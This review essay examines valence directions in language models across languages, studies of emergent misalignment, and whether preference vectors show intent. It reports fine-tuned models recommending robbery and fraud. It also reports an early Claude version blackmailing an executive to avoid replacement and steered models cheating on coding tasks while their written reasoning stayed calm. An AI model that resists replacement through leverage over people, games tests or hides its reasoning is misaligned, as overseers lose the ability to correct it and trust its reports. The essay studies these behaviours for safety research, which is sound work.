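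The paper also compares directions from stories in different languages. The cosine was 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and only 0.16 between English and French. The last figure is far below the 0.69–0.80 that Sikora and colleagues estimated for English and French in aligned word vectors. Nine stories are bound to give a noisier direction than a thousand rated words, so the low figure doesn't show that the model represents valence separately in English and French.

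Two directions with a low cosine can still sort texts the same way. Suppose the English direction is (1, 0) and the French one is (0.4, 0.92), which gives a cosine of 0.4. If film reviews vary a lot in the first number and hardly in the second, both directions will put them in nearly the same order. The success in Japanese, Arabic and Russian is therefore compatible with modest cosines.

*From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) told models in a prompt that they were, for example, native speakers of Dutch who knew no other language, then asked them whether a word was positive or negative. Probes could read valence from the activations more reliably with Chinese prompts than with Dutch ones. But the models judged Chinese words in Roman letters when acting as Dutch speakers, and Dutch words when acting as Chinese speakers. So the result shows that the language of the prompt affects the activations,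 but it provides little evidence about what Dutch or Chinese speakers consider good.

The evidence therefore suggests that multilingual models partly share a valence direction across languages. There is good evidence of a pull towards English in the older models that Havaldar and colleagues tested. For newer models, there is evidence that answers vary with language, but little evidence about whether concepts' positions along the valence direction shift to match the judgements of each language's speakers.

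### What differences between languages reveal about the cause

If a model learns valence from text, its vectors should differ between languages wherever the texts differ. The mismatches that Thompson and colleagues found fit this, since they were smaller between more similar cultures, but they concern meaning in general. Even the different ratings of "impressed" and "impressionato" are weak evidence about valuation, because the words may not refer to the same thing. A better test would compare two languages' words for exactly the same thing, such as a particular food, that the two cultures clearly value differently.

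The shared direction could have several causes. One possibility is that people everywhere live in the same world, where malaria causes fever and death whatever language the patients speak.

Another possible reason for similar arrangements across languages is that people have similar habits when they write. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) collected ratings of 100,000 words from 24 text collections in ten languages, including Korean, Arabic and Indonesian. In all ten, both common and rare words leaned towards the positive. Words also tended to keep their emotional content in translation. The positive lean is hard to explain by facts about the world, which contains plenty of misery. Dodds and colleagues see it as a sign of human sociability.

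The results for colours suggest a third possibility, that people share some reactions that are neither facts about harm nor habits of writing. Grey is harmless, yet people across the 23 cultures rated it as bad. Adams and Osgood also found that people tended to rate brighter colours as better. People may simply like light, and their writing would then reflect that preference in every language.

Languages also aren't independent samples. People translate books and news, many Wikipedia articles start as translations from English, and websites publish the same page in a dozen languages. Some of the agreement between vectors from different languages could therefore come from shared text. Vectors trained on languages with few translations, or on texts from before two cultures were in regular contact, would help separate the effect of shared text from the other causes.

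The published ratings would already allow a more informative test than any of these comparisons: checking whether vectors match their own language's speakers better than they match foreigners. Turkish is a good candidate because its ratings differ most from the English ones. The Turkish vectors had a correlation of 0.73 with Turkish ratings, which in turn had a correlation of 0.87 with English ratings. If the vectors are related to English opinion only through what it shares with Turkish opinion, their correlation with the English ratings should be about

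0.73 × 0.87 ≈ 0.64

With nearly 400 words, a drop in the correlation from 0.73 to 0.64 should be large enough to detect. Such a drop would mean the vectors had picked up something specific to Turkish speakers' judgements. If the correlation with English ratings stayed at 0.73 or rose, the vectors would have captured only what both groups agree on, and the differences between their ratings might be noise or translation problems.

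## Does training in one bad behaviour spread because bad concepts lie close together?

Bad behaviour probably spreads only partly because bad concepts lie close together. A language model trained in one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The model's activations partly predict which questions will get bad answers. But the effect also seems to depend on whether the training examples suggest bad intentions, and closeness between subjects can't explain that.

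### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* the following year. They gave GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The second figure is probably a better guide to how far the behaviour spreads.

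Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asks for insecure code for a security class. The assistant's code was nearly the same as before, but the misalignment on other subjects largely disappeared.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it doesn't require code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned about as easily, so the bad advice wasn't simply undoing that training.

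### Is there a shared direction?

If different kinds of bad training change a model in the same way, their effects should lie along similar directions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on good answers from its average on bad ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Nadaf reports that Arturi and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap in the models' weights, which training on different narrow tasks changed along some of the same directions.

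The overlap may not extend to all bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note that Soligo and colleagues mostly found cosines above 0.8 between directions from different training sets, and repeat the comparison with a wider range of data. In one of their sets, about unpopular tastes, the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content.

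| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

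The directions were similar when both sets were ordinary conversation, even if one was about medicine and the other about music. They were much less similar when one set was code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a direction found by subtraction may also encode content or style, so the lower similarity could reflect a difference in form more than in badness.

Ablation gives stronger evidence that the directions differ. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same general concept of evil, removing either should have reduced the rate.

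### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model has a general distinction between good and evil, and that training it in any bad behaviour pushes everything it does towards evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a version of this on the website of their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call Betley's result a minor piece of good news, because it suggests that training a model to behave well in one respect could improve its behaviour in others. But they doubt that the model's "goodness" direction matches real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. (Whether a model with such a direction would pursue goodness is a matter for the next section.)

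If training reverses a general distinction like this, all kinds of bad training should produce much the same direction and the same range of bad behaviour. A little good training should also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

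A second explanation is that different harms already lay close together before fine-tuning, so training on one also affects its neighbours. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" in Gemma's input table had a similar side effect on the word "kind". Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, suggest that something similar may cause emergent misalignment, because many models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as grammatical correctness, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, bad behaviour should spread most to whatever was closest beforehand, and models that confuse kinds of goodness more should be more prone to emergent misalignment. One apparent problem for the second prediction is that Cho and colleagues found confusion between moral and grammatical goodness mainly in open models, whereas emergent misalignment first appeared in GPT-4o, a closed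 model. They tested only a smaller relative of GPT-4o, though, so the two findings can't be compared directly.

The third explanation is that the model imitates a type of character it learned from text. Human writing contains villains, con artists and cynics, and a model has to predict what they will say. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the model's representation of such characters, because they are likely to give those answers. The characters also do other bad things, so the model does too. If this explanation is right, the bad behaviour should fit a recognisable type, and its spread should depend on whether the training examples reveal something about the person giving the answers.

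### Can closeness predict where bad behaviour spreads?

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict its behaviour afterwards. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured the cosine similarity between each question's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). Questions further from the training prompts tended to get less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

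These figures overstate how precise the prediction is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a different method and could predict between 22% and 52% of the variation in how well fine-tuned models behaved, which is still a lot for a prediction made before the training.

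A simplified model shows why closeness would have this effect. Suppose a program gives a bad answer whenever the score w · x is high, where x is the activation for the question and w is a list of weights. One step of training it to answer a question t badly adds a small multiple of t to the weights:

w′ = w + ηt

The score for any other question x then rises by η(t · x). In these invented vectors, the first number stands for asking for advice, the second for medicine and the third for programming. The program trains on the first question, with η = 0.1.

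| Question | Invented vector | Rise in the score for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| A medical question | (3, 4, 0) | 2.5 |
| A question about making money | (3, 0, 0) | 0.9 |
| A program to complete | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |

Training on a bad answer to the medical question also makes a bad answer to a question about money more likely, because both questions ask for advice. This can happen without a good–evil direction in the program's activations.

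However, the closeness here is between questions, not between bad concepts. Li and colleagues also compared questions with training prompts, so their result doesn't show that fraud and bad medical advice were close together. It shows which questions get bad answers, but not why a model that has learned to give wrong medical advice would recommend robbing a bank instead of just giving poor financial advice. The simplified program avoids this problem only because it has a single score for all bad answers. A real model would need some reason to treat bad answers alike, such as a general distinction between good and evil, closeness between the harms, or a character who gives both kinds of bad advice.

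In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, but that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more stable and more efficient. This solution is not obvious to people, since experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### Why the class matters

The closeness of subjects does not easily explain the result of the security class control. The assistant writes almost the same insecure code in both sets of training examples, so if bad behaviour spread from insecure code to crime because the two subjects were close, it should have spread from the class examples too.

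Closeness could still explain the control result, because a model's activations depend on the request as well as the code. Code that someone wants for a class may lie far from other harms, while code that secretly endangers the user may lie close to them. Measuring the distances would test this. If so, the closeness is between kinds of act, such as deceiving a person and robbing one, rather than between subjects. The control is also compatible with a general good–evil distinction, because giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for isn't evil.

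The idea of a character explains the control most naturally. Nadaf describes the training examples as evidence about who wrote them. To see how this could work, suppose that one author in 100 is malicious, and that malicious authors are 18 times as likely as honest ones to slip an unrequested flaw into a program. (These numbers are invented.) The odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 99. After two flawed programs they are

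(1/99) × 18 × 18 ≈ 3.3

or more than 3 to 1. If the user asked for the flaws, honest authors would supply them too, so the code says almost nothing about the author and the odds hardly change. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but a model that has learned to predict text from many kinds of author may have learned to respond to such evidence.

Further results from Wang and colleagues suggest that intentions matter. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 flawed code samples that people had written for real software, and on about 5,000 poor answers that people had given to maths questions. As long as the models stayed coherent, less than 1% of their answers were misaligned. Wrong maths answers that GPT-4o had produced on request did cause misalignment. If models treated everything bad alike, honest mistakes should have had the same effect as deliberate ones. However, training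 on human answers quickly made the models incoherent, and those that stayed coherent may have had too little training to show the effect.

The control result may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model. The first step of training on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the same step on the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found the effect fragile. In their experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this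 was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

### Villains in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked for characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after bad training, then steered the model with each one. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the others are active on sarcasm, such as long passages of satirically bad advice.

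The researchers also rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a character called AntiGPT.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with them. The search returned stories about villains, domination and the use of power to do harm. This fits the explanation that models learn to connect different kinds of badness from human writing. But adding more such writing doesn't always make a model much worse, since Tice and colleagues' stories about bad AI had a small effect.

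Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training had different effects, which we wouldn't expect if training only reversed a good–evil distinction. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's behaviour matched a single feature, so if the models are taking on characters, those characters are mixtures.

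Another OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that bad training also weakens some features, and that reactivating certain ones makes the model behave well again. Subtracting many of these from a normal model does little to make it misbehave. Bad training therefore seems to weaken the model's helpful assistant character as well as strengthen a villainous one. If it only moved the model along a single axis from good to evil, adding and subtracting these features should have opposite effects.

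### Did the character exist before the bad training?

Nadaf looked for the character in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so differences between the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code.

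The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space. Two random sets of four directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions would have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The model therefore represented recklessness similarly whether the speaker was discussing medicine or code.

Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The structure that produces the misalignment therefore seems to exist before fine-tuning.

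It is less clear whether this structure is a character. "Reckless" is a bad quality and "careful" a good one, so Nadaf's directions could just as easily represent valence, or how the model judges the speaker, as a type of person. Removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Because Nadaf used a post-trained model, the directions could also come from post-training instead of human writing.

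Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. After fine-tuning, how evil an answer was depended on how far the question lay from the training data. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, though the models differed widely, with −0.66 in Olmo and 0.69 in Gemma. The result is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a persona that behaves the same way everywhere, but a weaker one against a persona that appears mainly in situations like those in the training examples.

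Most villains are bad in many ways, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is imitating a character or drawing on a general distinction between good and evil. It would help to train a model on a character with mixed qualities, such as a doctor who is rude to patients but gives them honest and correct advice. If the model became rude but stayed honest on other subjects, that would be evidence for imitation. If rudeness also led to lies and crime, a general distinction between good and evil, or closeness between kinds of badness, would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could also measure the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions and a valence direction found from ordinary words or stories. This would test more directly whether the grouping of good and bad concepts is related to emergent misalignment.

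## Does the arrangement show intent?

The good–bad grouping doesn't show intent by itself, because it also appears in word vectors such as GloVe's, which are only a table of numbers and can't act. A language model can at least choose what to write, and experiments on Claude show that its vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions influence those choices. Whether that counts as intent depends on how one defines intent.

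In ordinary use, someone who intends an outcome chooses an action because they expect it to bring the outcome about, and usually tries another if the first fails. People who see intent in the arrangement might mean that developers arranged the concepts this way on purpose, or that the model itself favours the good end and acts on it. But the model may only represent what people favour without sharing their preferences, as a restaurant guide records what diners like.

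### Did developers put it there?

Ordinary next-token training has no rule about where to place good and bad concepts, but the grouping appears anyway. If developers had placed good concepts together on purpose, we would expect to find a training step that does this, and the grouping should weaken without it. Engineers have built such steps. For example, Pham and colleagues trained word vectors using a thesaurus and a penalty for placing a word too near its opposite.

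Developers choose to train on human writing and can expect the grouping to follow, but expecting a result is different from aiming at it. Someone who drives to work knows the trip will wear down the tyres but doesn't drive for that reason.

Post-training is deliberate, but it gives developers only partial control. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that developers tell a model to be helpful and honest but can't cover every situation, so the model may fall back on what it learned about human behaviour from text. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed the open model Olmo 3 through the stages of its post-training. Developers design the data for these stages to demonstrate good values, yet the model became less safe after the stage that trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The presence of a value in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it.

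Future developers might arrange the vectors on purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest choosing training text that shows people handling emotions well, and linking some of it to AI characters, so that a model's emotional patterns start out healthier. The resulting vectors might look much like those from ordinary text, so evidence of intent would have to come from records of what the developers decided and why.

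### What Claude chooses

To find out whether the emotion vectors influence Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, social, neutral and unsafe ones. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it would prefer, A or B, and compared how strongly it favoured each letter as its answer. The 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions covered every pair in both orders, so a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

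They turned the answers into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. An activity gains points when Claude prefers it to another, and gains more the higher the other's score. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured its activations at the words that named the activity. The more active the "blissful" vector was, the higher the activity's score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74. Either vector alone could therefore account for about half the variation in the scores. But fraud is a hostile act, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help with it, so a strong "hostile" activation would go with a low score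 even if the vector had no influence on the choice.

The researchers tested for that influence by steering. They split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector, half as long as a typical activation, to Claude's activations at the words for the activities in one group. They left the other group unchanged and repeated all the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

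On the usual chess scale, the chance that an activity with a lead of D points wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 212 points gives a 77% chance and a lead of 303 gives 85%. These are large effects, but small beside the 1,882-point gap between being trusted with something important and defrauding the elderly. Raising the fraud score by 212 points would bring it to 795, still far below the score for spreadsheets.

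Adding any large vector might disturb the model's answers, so results from two vectors alone would not be convincing. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 35 emotion vectors. The vectors that had correlated most strongly with the scores before steering also changed them most, in the same direction, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.85. A general disturbance would not be expected to produce this pattern, so the result is good evidence that the emotion vectors help cause the preferences Claude states.

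It is less clear what the steering changed. Adding "blissful" at the words "format data into tables" might make Claude favour the task more, or it might make the question seem to describe a more pleasant task, and the scores would rise in either case.

### Feelings, aims and endorsement

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything. The "afraid" vector is active both when Claude reads about a frightened stranger and when it plays a character with something to fear, so its activity can't show that anyone is experiencing fear. The vectors also change with the current text, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers point out that this difference may matter less than it seems, because a language model can attend to earlier text at any point and so has less need to keep an emotion active throughout.

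The experiment also doesn't show that Claude has stable aims. Claude only had to give a single letter, and nothing happened to it as a result. Someone with a lasting aim would pursue it in different situations, even when that meant giving something up.

MINT Research, a group that works on AI and ethics, tested whether models' values are at least consistent by checking whether their rankings were monotonic, meaning that they never went down along a series where they should go up. On average, the rankings were monotonic only 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and the base version of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, scored lowest, at 10.1%. Letting a model reason before it answered generally raised its score.

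Other base models already have a clear valence direction, so the low score of GLM's base version suggests that a model can represent good and bad without having consistent preferences. But base models are also bad at following instructions, and GLM's may have scored low because it handled the questions badly.

Endorsing a preference means standing by it on reflection. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette but wish they didn't. The researchers asked Claude what it would prefer, which doesn't show whether it would endorse that preference. They were also able to change the preference by adding a vector, without giving Claude any reason to change its mind.

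### Good to people, or good to the character?

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A descriptive representation captures a fact about something, such as the fact that people like it. An evaluative representation captures how much the system itself favours the thing and helps determine what the system chooses. If the model's good–bad representations are all descriptive, it "only represents what people favour".

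There is plenty of evidence that models have descriptive knowledge of human values. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. A single direction in the embeddings of pretrained models could sort pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones. This requires a model to represent what people enjoy, but it doesn't require the model to want those things itself.

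Evidence for an evaluative representation has to come from the model's own choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted linear probes to a model's activations just before its reply to predict which tasks it would choose. The study reports that these probes predicted the model's preferences better than descriptive features could. This comparison matters because the model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by detecting the topic.

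Changing the character that the model plays gives a sharper test, because a villain and a helpful assistant can agree about what people call good and still want different things. These invented tasks show the difference:

| Task | How people judge it | Helpful assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort someone who is grieving | good | prefers it | avoids it |
| Trick a pensioner out of their savings | bad | avoids it | prefers it |

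A valence direction should rank comforting someone above tricking them whichever character the model plays, while an evaluative direction should reverse that ranking when the model plays an evil character. Gilg and colleagues looked for an evaluative direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B and found a "preference vector" that predicts the models' choices and changes them when used for steering. The models use largely the same vector when they play an evil character whose preferences are opposite to the assistant's.

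Something in these models resembles favouring, but it depends on which character the model is playing rather than on what people call good. This is evidence against a fixed attraction to the good end of the model's valence direction.

A good–bad pattern in a model doesn't necessarily affect its choices. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) tries to separate what a network represents from what affects its output by comparing base and post-trained versions of a small Gemma model on a hundred moral dilemmas from fiction. In Claude, steering with emotion vectors can change its stated choices. Removing those vectors would show how much its ordinary choices depend on them.

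### "It comes from co-occurrence, so there is no intent"

This argument is partly right. If patterns in human writing are enough to produce the grouping, we should expect to find it whether or not a model has purposes of its own, so finding it gives us no reason to think the model has any.

The arrangement's origin in word patterns doesn't show that the model has no intent. A vector that training derived from those patterns can still affect what the model does. Similarly, most people learn from others that certain mushrooms are poisonous, and that knowledge stops them from eating the mushrooms.

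Sofroniew and colleagues give a striking example. In a test scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of scenarios like this, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. (The version that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.)

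The "desperate" vector also became very active without any steering, when the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. So a direction learned from stories about desperate people seems to affect what the model does when it plays a character in a desperate situation.

This behaviour looks more like intent than choosing between A and B does, because Alex has a goal, avoiding replacement, and chooses blackmail to achieve it. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed the leverage it needed to achieve that goal.

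Sofroniew and colleagues think the result should not be dismissed even if the goal belongs to Alex, a character the model is only playing, because a model does all its work as an assistant by playing a character. A blackmail email sent in a real company would harm the victim whether or not the model was playing a character. However, a goal that comes with a character may disappear when the model stops playing it, so the result may not show that the model has lasting aims.

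The influence isn't always visible in what the model writes. In another test, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Steering with "desperate" made it cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

### "It knows what is good, so it will do good"

The arrangement also doesn't show that a model will act on human values. A model that groups kindness with health and cruelty with disease has evidently learned something about those values, but the same knowledge is useful for doing harm. A con artist has to know what pensioners hope for and fear, and a model that plays a convincing villain has to represent which acts people find cruel.

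Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving what it does. They also argue that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one concept out of all those it has. Their example is ChatGPT, which has said that people should not encourage someone's psychotic beliefs and has then encouraged such beliefs itself.

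Their main worry is about future systems much more capable than people, and current experiments can't settle that. But current models already show the separation they describe between a concept and its use. For example, the same preference vector serves both a helpful assistant and an evil character. In emergent misalignment, a little training on bad advice can make a helpful model harmful without teaching it what harm is.

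Steering a model towards pleasant emotions doesn't reliably improve its behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm", it became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Steering it away from these emotions made it harsher. A good friend sometimes gives unwelcome advice, and a direction for pleasant feelings doesn't separate such advice from unkindness.

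One participant in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether there is a natural concept of good for AI systems to discover, is more optimistic. He thinks leading models came to grasp what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely mirror human values. He sees this as evidence for his old belief that a mind better than ours at every kind of thinking would also be more moral.

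If he is right, a model's concept of good could be better than the average opinion in its training text. That would answer the objection that the concept is only a copy of what people say, but it wouldn't show that the model pursues what is good.

### Where would "kill all humans" fall?

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, suggested testing whether a model's values are like ours by checking whether the thought "kill all humans" lies nearer to things like sunshine and lollipops or to things like fear and death. The test relies on familiar things because we can identify the good end of a direction only by finding familiar good things there. A researcher who had been studying good–bad directions in two small models liked the idea and suggested using several well-defined concepts as reference points and placing more abstract ones between them.

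The obvious way to do this is to compute the sentence's projection on a valence direction. The word "kill" creates a problem, because it is unpleasant whatever its object. Even GloVe might pass the test by averaging the words' vectors. A better version would vary both the verb and the object, as in these invented projections:

| | Kill | Save |
|---|---|---|
| all humans | −4 | 3 |
| all germs | 1 | −1 |

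Changing "save" to "kill" lowers the projection by 7 for humans and raises it by 2 for germs, a difference of −7 − 2 = −9. If a program only averaged fixed word vectors, changing the verb would have the same effect for both objects, and the difference would be 0. A strongly negative value would mean that the model represents killing humans as bad because of who dies, not just because "kill" is an unpleasant word.

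Most language models would probably place "kill all humans" near the unpleasant end, since nearly everyone who writes about human extinction treats it as a catastrophe. That would show that the model has learned this judgement, but not that it would refuse to help with it, because a model playing a murderous robot needs the same judgement to make the robot frightening.

It would be more surprising if a model placed "kill all humans" among pleasant things, but this could have a harmless cause. The direction might measure something other than valence, such as how playful a text is. The phrase is also a catchphrase of Bender, a comic robot in the cartoon *Futurama*, so it may have appeared in many jokes in the model's training text. Researchers would need to try other wordings and directions found from other examples. If the model still placed human extinction among pleasant things, that would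 be a serious warning that it represents good differently than we do. It would be a strong reason to test what the model does, though not evidence of a plan.

The LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility that pleasantness is not important in how a model arranges concepts, so that it could place sunshine next to death and far from lollipops. The studies of emotions and word ratings make this unlikely for models trained on human writing.

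*Contra hard moral anti-realism* suggests that a link between "AI" and "evil" in the input table could affect how AI systems behave. A model could easily pick up such a link from science fiction. The idea is worth testing, given the effect that Tice and colleagues got from stories about good AI.

People can also manipulate projections. *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human* describes an independent project that found a direction for "pro-human values" in Olmo 3 and invited the public to write text that moves the model along or against it. Two of the project's initial hypotheses failed, and human raters have not finished evaluating the model's behaviour. Until someone completes that kind of evaluation, a high projection could mean that the model will treat people well or only that it has processed text that speaks warmly of them.

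Researchers could test for intent by applying the LessWrong question to choices. They could offer a model tasks that would help or harm humanity, describing the harm without labelling it as bad, and measure each task's projection on a preference vector like the one Gilg and colleagues found. They could then repeat the test after asking the model to play different characters, making the harmful task easier or more rewarding, or blocking the first route to the goal. If the model kept looking for ways to do harm across all these changes, that would be far stronger evidence of intent than the position of any phrase in its vectors.
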